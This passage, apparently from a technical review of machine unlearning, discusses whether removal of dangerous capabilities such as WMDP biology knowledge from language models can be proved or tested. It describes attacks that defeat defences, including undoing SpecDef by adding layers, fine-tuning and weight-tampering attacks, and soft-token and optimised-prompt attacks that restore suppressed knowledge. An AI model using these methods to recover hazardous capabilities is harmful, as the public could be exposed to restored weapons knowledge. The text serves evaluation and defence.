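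An average can hide a large failure on rare inputs. Suppose questions about making weapons account for one input in a thousand. An average divergence of 0.01 would then allow a divergence of 10 on those questions, enough for the two models to give completely different answers. Dine and Furon say that their bounds hold on average and not for each example. They also note that some unlearning methods for language models shift the output probabilities in a similar way, so the theorems may help in choosing the strength of those shifts. But the guarantee covers only behaviour before anyone retrains the model. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had almost exactly the right outputs and still relearned Korean much faster than the reference model.

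### Slowing down fine-tuning

A guarantee about retraining would come closest to what a developer of an open-weight model needs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to make fine-tuning provably slow. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, and where the loss curves sharply, large steps overshoot. If *L* is the largest curvature, the usual safe step size is about 1/*L*. For one standard form of gradient descent, the bound on the number of steps needed to make the slope smaller than *e* is proportional to

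(*L* × distance)² / *e*²,

where "distance" is how far the weights must travel to a solution.

The paper's method, SpecDef, raises *L* without changing what the model does. In a toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, a developer can replace *w* with two weights, α*w* and 1/α, whose product is still *w*, so the output stays the same. But a small change to the second weight now has an effect proportional to α. With squared error, the curvature in that direction grows with α², so an α of 10,000 shrinks the safe step by a factor of 100 million. SpecDef does something similar to a few of a model's weight matrices. It multiplies their largest *singular values*, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input, and inserts a layer that cancels the effect. This aims to make safe steps too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

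Rosati and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned the biology in WMDP. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, models treated with earlier methods relearned it within a few dozen steps. The RMU model scored above 60 per cent after 23 steps and the NPO model after 46. With α = 10,000, SpecDef made training break down at every learning rate they tried, usually after about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. Other abilities changed by no more than about one percentage point, though the multiplier has to be large enough for the defence to work. On a 20-billion-parameter model, α = 1,000 cut the average run from 580 steps to 16 at one learning rate, but the average final score was 67 per cent, above the attacker's target.

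The same comparison included a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strictly filtered data. It took 126 steps to pass 60 per cent, far fewer than the 10,000 that *Deep Ignorance* reported such models could resist. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the filtered model started at 40.8 per cent on this test, which suggests that a model can answer some questions from the options alone. But they show how much a claim of resistance depends on the attacker's settings and on the test.

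SpecDef's security fails against an attacker who understands it. In the toy model, the attacker can multiply the two weights together and recover *w*. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general result for a network of *n* layers whose largest singular value is *M*. By adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* simple layers, an attacker can reduce that value to

*M*^(1/*k*).

If *M* is 10,000, an attacker can reduce it to 100 by adding one extra layer for each original layer, or to 10 by adding three. If *M* is squared to 100 million, the attacker needs only seven extra layers for each original layer to reduce it to 10. In experiments on one treated layer, accuracy recovered within a few steps once the attacker had added enough layers.

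Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under common assumptions about a network's inputs and components, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The attack therefore applies to all defences that work by raising curvature, including ones nobody has designed yet. It doesn't apply to defences that increase the other term in the bound, the distance to a solution. Rosati and colleagues see little hope for such defences because a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. But real removal should increase the distance, since a model that never learned a subject should start further from a solution, though nobody has proved how much further.

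SpecDef also slows all fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for harmless uses. The analysis excludes attackers who can distil the model into a new one, which would bypass the defence because SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

### What remains open to proof

Some guarantees exist but depend on a premise that needs testing. Theorems or counterexamples rule out others, and at least one important guarantee has been neither proved nor disproved.

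| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An unlearned model is hardly more capable than the reference model, even after fine-tuning | Follows from a certificate, but nobody has certified unlearning in a language model |
| Removing the influence of listed documents removes the capability | False in general, because other documents may teach it |
| A small *k* for each prompt limits what a user learns from many prompts | False, as Cohen proves |
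| Raising curvature protects open weights from a skilled attacker | Ruled out under the assumptions of Rosati and colleagues |
| Restoring the capability needs at least a stated amount of data or computation | Unproved |

The last claim would be the most useful, but it would probably be hard to prove. A proof would have to cover every training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. An attacker could also start from a different model that already has the capability or learns it more easily, so no guarantee about one model can force the attacker to do more work than the easiest alternative requires. A more modest theorem might cover a particular class of training methods and establish how much data they need, which would at least exclude the most common attacks.

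The best argument for pursuing proofs is that defences have passed their designers' tests and then failed. At the lowest learning rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, RepNoise withstood 510 steps of retraining, but at every higher rate it failed within about 40 steps. A theorem covers attacks that nobody has thought to try, and a proof that a method can't work can save developers from refining it. With a certificate, developers would also no longer have to search the unlearned model for hidden traces of the forget set, and could concentrate on testing what a reference model can learn from everything else. The reference model could be smaller than the released one, though the results might then not carry over.

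The first argument for relying on tests is that a dangerous capability is hard to define. A theorem needs an exact set of inputs and a rule for scoring the answers, but the harm depends on what people manage to do with the model. Tests can include expert questions and realistic attempts at retraining, and they apply to the finished weights regardless of how those were produced. They can also reveal what a valid guarantee doesn't cover, as Diwan and colleagues' test of VaultGemma did. One successful attack is enough to show that the capability is still accessible, but a failed attack is evidence only about that attacker's method and budget.

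Tests are better than proofs at supporting claims about capabilities in current language models. The available proofs cover single records, single prompts, linear predictors or average behaviour, and a model can retain a capability even when all four kinds of guarantee hold. A proof is more useful to a company that has promised to delete a customer's records, because that promise is about the records themselves.

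## How to measure the risk that a capability is recovered

A test of whether someone can recover a capability has to specify who is trying, what access, data and computing power they have, and what counts as success. It also needs a baseline, which is how well the same person would do with a model that never had the capability. Two tests of the same model can give opposite results if they differ on any of these points.

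### The attacker and the target

A model may pass a test in which the attacker can only send prompts but fail one in which the attacker can also change the weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which tries to detect answers that a model is concealing, counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. The unlearning methods RMU and NPO meet that criterion. But according to the paper, light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, so models treated with them could fail a test designed for open-weight models.

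The result also depends on the attacker's data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. After fifty steps of training on background text that never mentioned the secret, the model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3 per cent. One step of training on the secret raised the probability above 90 per cent. Someone who can train on the secret already knows it, so this quick recovery matters little for confidentiality. For a dangerous capability, a more realistic attacker has some relevant text but not the answers to the test, as in the experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*.

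Testers should decide in advance what score counts as recovery and look at more than the model's most likely answer. Ren and colleagues warn that a model may assign the correct answer a high probability even when it outputs a different one. An attacker who can check answers may need only one correct attempt in a hundred.

### What the attacker could achieve anyway

In the dispute over the 2010 census, simple guessing was right about more people than the Census Bureau's attack. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate someone could achieve without the protected data. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), which examines what differential privacy guarantees against practical attackers, likewise notes that a limit on reconstruction is uninformative without this baseline.

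For a language model, the lowest baseline is the score from guessing, including tricks such as picking the longest answer. A stricter baseline is the reference model's score after the same attack, because an attack that involves training may teach the model the capability rather than recover it. Suppose fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score from 25 to 62 per cent. If it also raises the reference model's score from 25 to 60 per cent, at most about two points of the unlearned model's gain come from what was left in its weights. If the reference model only reaches 30 per cent, most of the gain comes from what was left.

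### Tests that teach the answers

Many published tests lack this comparison. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that both retraining and prompts can supply the knowledge a test is supposed to detect.

The retraining experiment used Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU benchmark existed. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the same collection. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had never seen those answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing, and some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Testers who did the same to an unlearned model could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger largely avoided this problem by choosing facts unrelated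 to one another.

The prompt attack uses a program that searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. In an earlier study, such strings had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

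A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could encode the answers. This doesn't prove that it does, especially as the search used fewer than ten questions.

They therefore tried to use a string to transfer knowledge from one model to another. They fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then used seven of the questions to find a string that worked well on this fine-tuned model. Placing the string before questions to the original Llama model raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that prompts can inject knowledge. The string may also have helped the model use biology knowledge it already had, so a string found without the memorised answers would be a useful control.

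Some retraining results don't have this weakness. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning it on just five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4, and five examples can hardly teach that much biology.

### The effect of the question format

With the optimised string, the unlearned model chose the correct letter for 53.9 per cent of the biology questions, but answered only 26.3 per cent correctly when it had to write the answer. Retraining results also depended on the format. An NPO model recovered the original model's accuracy when judged by the letter it preferred, but much less of it when judged by the probability it gave to the text of each answer.

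The answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues measured the shortest prompt that would make a model give the correct answer. When the models only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both made the correct answer slightly harder to elicit. When the models had to write the answer, RMU made it harder to elicit for biology and computer security, while NPO tended to make it easier than in the original model.

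Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible to the model and should reflect how people will use it. They recommend that testers report an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may supply, and give results for several answer formats. They also suggest using tests of memorisation as a strict check. If a model still reproduces a text it was meant to forget from a very short prompt, unlearning has failed, but passing is only weak evidence that it has succeeded.

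These experiments cover only a few unlearning methods, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they show that the problems exist but not how many published results they affect.

### Producing text the model never saw

A model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of several thousand numbers, before processing it. Someone with the weights can choose these numbers directly, creating *soft tokens* that correspond to no word. Researchers had used soft tokens to extract supposedly forgotten text. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the attack works just as well on text that a model has never seen (*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*).

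One study measured how many soft tokens it took to make versions of Llama 2 produce answers from TOFU. The average was 3.07 for a model that had never trained on TOFU, 2.95 for one that had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning. None of the differences was statistically significant. Soft tokens could also elicit random strings, which are almost certainly absent from any training set. One token could elicit 150 random characters, and ten could elicit more than 400.

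A soft-token attack adjusts the soft tokens until the model produces the desired text, so the tester must already have that text and may simply be putting it into the input. A single soft token has ample room for it. A random string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits, while a soft token made of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits.

For a capability, the tester can require a single set of soft tokens to work on many questions that were not used to find it. This makes it much harder to force particular answers, but the experiment with the memorised biology test suggests that the tokens could still supply some knowledge. The tester could measure how much by running the same attack on a reference model.

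### Calculating the recovery cost ratio

Let *C*(*s*) be the smallest amount of training that testers have found to bring a model to a score of *s*. At that score, the recovery cost ratio is

*R*(*s*) = *C*_treated(*s*) / *C*_reference(*s*).

Suppose an unlearned model needs 1 million training tokens to regain 60 per cent accuracy, and a reference model needs 100 million to reach the same score. The ratio is 0.01, which indicates suppression. If the unlearned model needed 95 million tokens, the ratio would be 0.95, which would be good evidence of removal against the attacks tried.

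The comparison is fair only if both models get the same training text and the same test. Testers should also tune the learning rate separately for each model, because a rate that suits one may work badly for the other. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure, the *Anamnesis Index*, which compares how long an unlearned model and a retrained model take to come within a set margin of the original accuracy.

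A high ratio can also mean that the treatment has damaged the model's ability to learn or use language. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for fine-tuned or altered models, therefore measures general abilities as well as safety. A developer could also retrain the treated model on an unrelated subject. If that takes unusually long too, some of the resistance comes from general damage.

### Measuring at several budgets

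A ratio at one score can hide large differences between models. In this invented example, two unlearned models, A and B, each need 1 million tokens to reach 60 per cent, so each has a ratio of 0.01 at that score:

| Training tokens | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Reference model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 57 | 26 | 25 |
| 1 million | 60 | 60 | 30 |
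| 10 million | 61 | 66 | 44 |
| 100 million | 62 | 70 | 60 |

An attacker who needs only 50 per cent accuracy can get it from A with 10,000 tokens. B would appear to have lost the capability in a test that stopped at 100,000 tokens, but with more training it becomes more capable than A. The full curves show these differences, and readers can use them to calculate the ratio at whatever score matters to them. Lee and colleagues plotted such curves for suppressed, distilled and filtered models.

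One experiment shows how much the choice of budget can matter. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts, then trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten them. The model relearned the taught facts faster than a control that had seen the same names, answers and sentence forms, but not which answer belonged to which name. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by 16, so a test at 16 updates would have missed it. Zhou therefore averaged the results over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Compared with learning facts the model had never seen, earlier teaching saved about 18 per cent of the updates.

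This was ordinary forgetting, but the control would also suit deliberate unlearning. It separates knowledge of a fact from familiarity with the words in it. Zhou also found that models with the same training history but different random seeds differed by more than the preset margin for calling two models equivalent. One reference model is therefore not enough, because its difference from the treated model may be due to chance.

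Another way to use a reference model is to compare how much it and the unlearned model each regain from the same amount of further training. *UNO* (2025) did this for image generators, using 20 examples and 50 updates. The unlearned models regained less of the forgotten class than a retrained reference model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each figure came from a single run, but the contrast suggests that success on one dataset may not carry over to another.

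### When there is no reference model

A developer who wants to remove something learned in fine-tuning can usually train a reference model, because repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set takes fairly little compute. For knowledge from pretraining, the developer can train smaller models with and without the relevant documents and measure the ratio on those. The ratio may differ for the full model, since larger models often need less training to learn something new.

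One can also measure how quickly the treated model learns comparable material that it certainly never saw, as Zhou did with unused invented facts. This works well for facts, because one can invent matching sets of them. It is much harder to find a skill that is as difficult as the removed one, as closely related to what the model already knows, and entirely new to it.

A developer could also compare how much training a model needs to relearn a capability with how much it needed to learn it originally. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) does this for models that control robots. The pretrained models recovered their peak performance in less than 10 per cent of the original number of training steps, whereas models without pretraining often needed about as many steps as before, or more. The paper concludes that the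 pretrained models had kept most of the knowledge. That is plausible, but a model that has since learned other tasks may also learn a new one faster. Comparing with the original training therefore can't fully replace comparing with a reference model.

If none of these comparisons is possible, the developer can still report how much training is needed to restore the capability. This is useful for judging risk, but it can't show how much of the capability was still in the weights.

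### A limit on an informed attacker

Privacy research has a more formal way to include the baseline. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the model's weights, how the developer trained it, and every training record except one. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

Let *Z* be the missing record, drawn from a distribution that represents what the attacker already believes. The attacker's method *A* turns the weights θ into a guess, and *d* measures how far the guess is from the truth. Training is (η, γ)-*reconstruction robust* if, for every attack and every set of other records,

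Pr[*d*(*Z*, *A*(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

So γ limits the chance of a guess within η of the truth. The baseline, κ, is the chance that the best guess made without looking at the model would be that close. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, then γ is at most

κ × e^ε.

Here ε is defined for datasets that differ by the replacement of one record. Suppose the missing record is a random six-digit code, so κ is one in a million. With ε = 5, the attacker's chance of recovering it is at most 148 in a million, or about one in 6,700. If the missing record is a diagnosis equally likely to be positive or negative, κ is 0.5. The formula then gives a limit of 74, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the attacker could become more than 99 per cent sure. The same ε can therefore protect a long, unpredictable record well but barely protect a yes-or-no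 fact.

Balle and colleagues also carried out such attacks. They trained many small image classifiers, each with a different picture in place of the missing one, and then trained another network to reconstruct the picture from a classifier's weights. It produced recognisable pictures. The attack failed when they didn't know the random initial weights, and differentially private training stopped it even with a large ε. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) builds on this definition and argues for testing an attacker who chooses from a finite list of candidates, because success then corresponds more closely to a real loss of privacy.

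A version for capabilities would need a set of tasks instead of a missing record, and a passing score *s* instead of a distance. It would also need a limit on the attacker's resources. A private record may exist nowhere else, but an attacker with enough text and computing power can teach a capability to almost any model. The condition might be that, for every attack *A* in a stated class that costs at most *B*,

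Pr[score(*A*(θ)) ≥ *s*] ≤ γ(*B*).

The baseline κ(*B*) would be the highest chance of success for any attack in the same class that starts from a reference model. If γ(*B*) is close to κ(*B*), the treated model gives the attacker little advantage. Experiments can estimate both values for the attacks that testers try, but nobody has proved such a limit for all attacks on a language model.

### Tampering with the weights

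Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that alter a model's weights or activations. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, saved eight versions from each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. Each attack had to work across questions, which makes it harder to force particular answers.

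The table shows results for six of the methods, using the version of each that best combined forgetting with general ability. The middle three columns give percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and the last column gives a score out of ten for the quality of longer answers. *Representation rerouting* is the method behind circuit breaking, and TAR trains a model to resist tampering.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
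|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Tampering recovers nearly all of the capability that representation rerouting suppresses, even though the method looks almost perfect when tested with prompts alone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, but it left the model barely able to write.

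Some attacks retrained the model on text from the forget set. The experiment had no reference model, so it can't show how much of the capability the model learned from that text rather than recovered. New learning probably explains little of the result, because models trained on filtered data have withstood far more retraining.

A company can also use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover from a model that it keeps on its own servers. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own attack, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. The estimate can still be too low, as it was on the other five, and the evidence is limited because all 65 models came from the same original.

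### Audits proposed in 2026

Several proposals are for auditing whether a developer has removed particular records, called the forget set. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) first check the audit test on a model that should certainly pass. A common test compares the forget set with records that the model never trained on. It reports the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group gets a higher score than one from the other, so 0.5 means that the scores don't distinguish the groups. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models again without the forget set. On a collection of books called BookMIA, these models got 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have failed both even though neither had trained on the forgotten books.

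The comparison books came from a different population. When the researchers used unseen books from the same source instead, one model's result moved from 0.257 to 0.523. (They didn't repeat this for the other.)

If the test works on a retrained model, their audit requires the unlearned model to meet three criteria. The test result must be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's loss on the forget set must have moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its loss on the retain set has changed little. The model must also remain almost as good at predicting other text. No setting of the three unlearning methods they tried met all three criteria. Four settings of gradient ascent averaged close to 0.5 on the test, but they made the model at least 12 times worse at predicting retained text. An auditor using only the first criterion would have mistaken this damage for forgetting.

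Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examine activations instead of answers. They train a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. If *Y* is the correct label, *B* the activations before unlearning and *U* those afterwards, the information about *Y* in the original activations splits into two parts:

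*I*(*Y*; *B*) = (information only in *B*) + (information shared by *B* and *U*).

They call the shared part residual knowledge. They found that it remained after all the major unlearning methods they tested, and that it was higher where known attacks succeeded more often. Their estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that unlearning worked. A high value has to be compared with a baseline, because a model trained on neither set might still tell them apart by subject.

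Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to be able to give users evidence of deletion. The developer calculates how much unlearning lowered the probability the model assigns to each text, and checks whether the size of the drop separates the forget set from the retain set. None of eleven existing methods met this criterion while also forgetting the data, keeping other knowledge and hiding which records had been deleted.

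Tiwary and colleagues then propose training the model to widen the gap. This makes the gap weaker evidence of removal, because a developer can produce it without removing anything. In their full system, the original model still writes the answers, and a filter rejects drafts that the audit would flag. This can work on a company's own servers, but it suppresses the capability without removing it.

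All three proposals concern records, so passing them wouldn't show that a capability is gone. But Gulati and Wunder's first step also applies to capabilities. Before using a test on an unlearned model, a developer can check that a model that never learned the capability passes it.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Testers can only report the best result among the attacks they tried, and another attack using the same resources may do better. A measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. According to Yoon and colleagues, researchers have used rewording, other languages, a little fine-tuning, less precise storage of the weights and changes to activations to expose knowledge that earlier tests missed. Ren and colleagues conclude that no existing test can conclusively verify removal in a language model.

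If 100 independent attempts of the same attack all fail, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about 3 per cent. That limit applies only to that attack with the same settings, not to one with a different learning rate or a better dataset.

Testers overestimate the recovery cost ratio if they attack the treated model poorly, and underestimate it if they train the reference model poorly. They therefore need to put similar effort into both, but a developer who wants a favourable result has an incentive to search harder for ways to train the reference model than for ways to attack the treated one.

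The lower limit still holds when a test gives a false positive. A test that teaches a model biology wrongly suggests that unlearning failed, but an attacker who used the same method would still end up with a capable model. Forcing a model to output a random string adds no such risk, because whoever did so already had the string.

### What a removal claim should report

With the following information, outsiders could judge a developer's claim to have removed a capability:

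- The tasks that define the capability, the answer formats and scoring rules, and the score that someone could get by guessing or by exploiting the wording of the questions.
- The version of the model tested, the treatment it received, and its general abilities before and after.
- The attacker's assumed access, including whether they can fine-tune the model, hold its weights or compare it with an earlier release.
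- The source and amount of the attacker's data, and any overlap with the test.
- Every attack tried, including the failures, with the range of settings and the computation used, and whether the testers knew how the defence worked.
- How the developer built the reference models, how many there were, and how they scored under the same attacks. If there were none, the report should identify the substitute and its weaknesses.
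- Scores for the treated and reference models at several budgets, the recovery cost ratio at stated scores, and the absolute amount of training required.
- The variation between repeated runs, and the largest budget tested.

Publishing everything could help attackers, because the details of the best attack show how to restore a dangerous capability. A developer can publish the budgets and results, and give the training text and exact settings only to outside evaluators who can repeat the tests.
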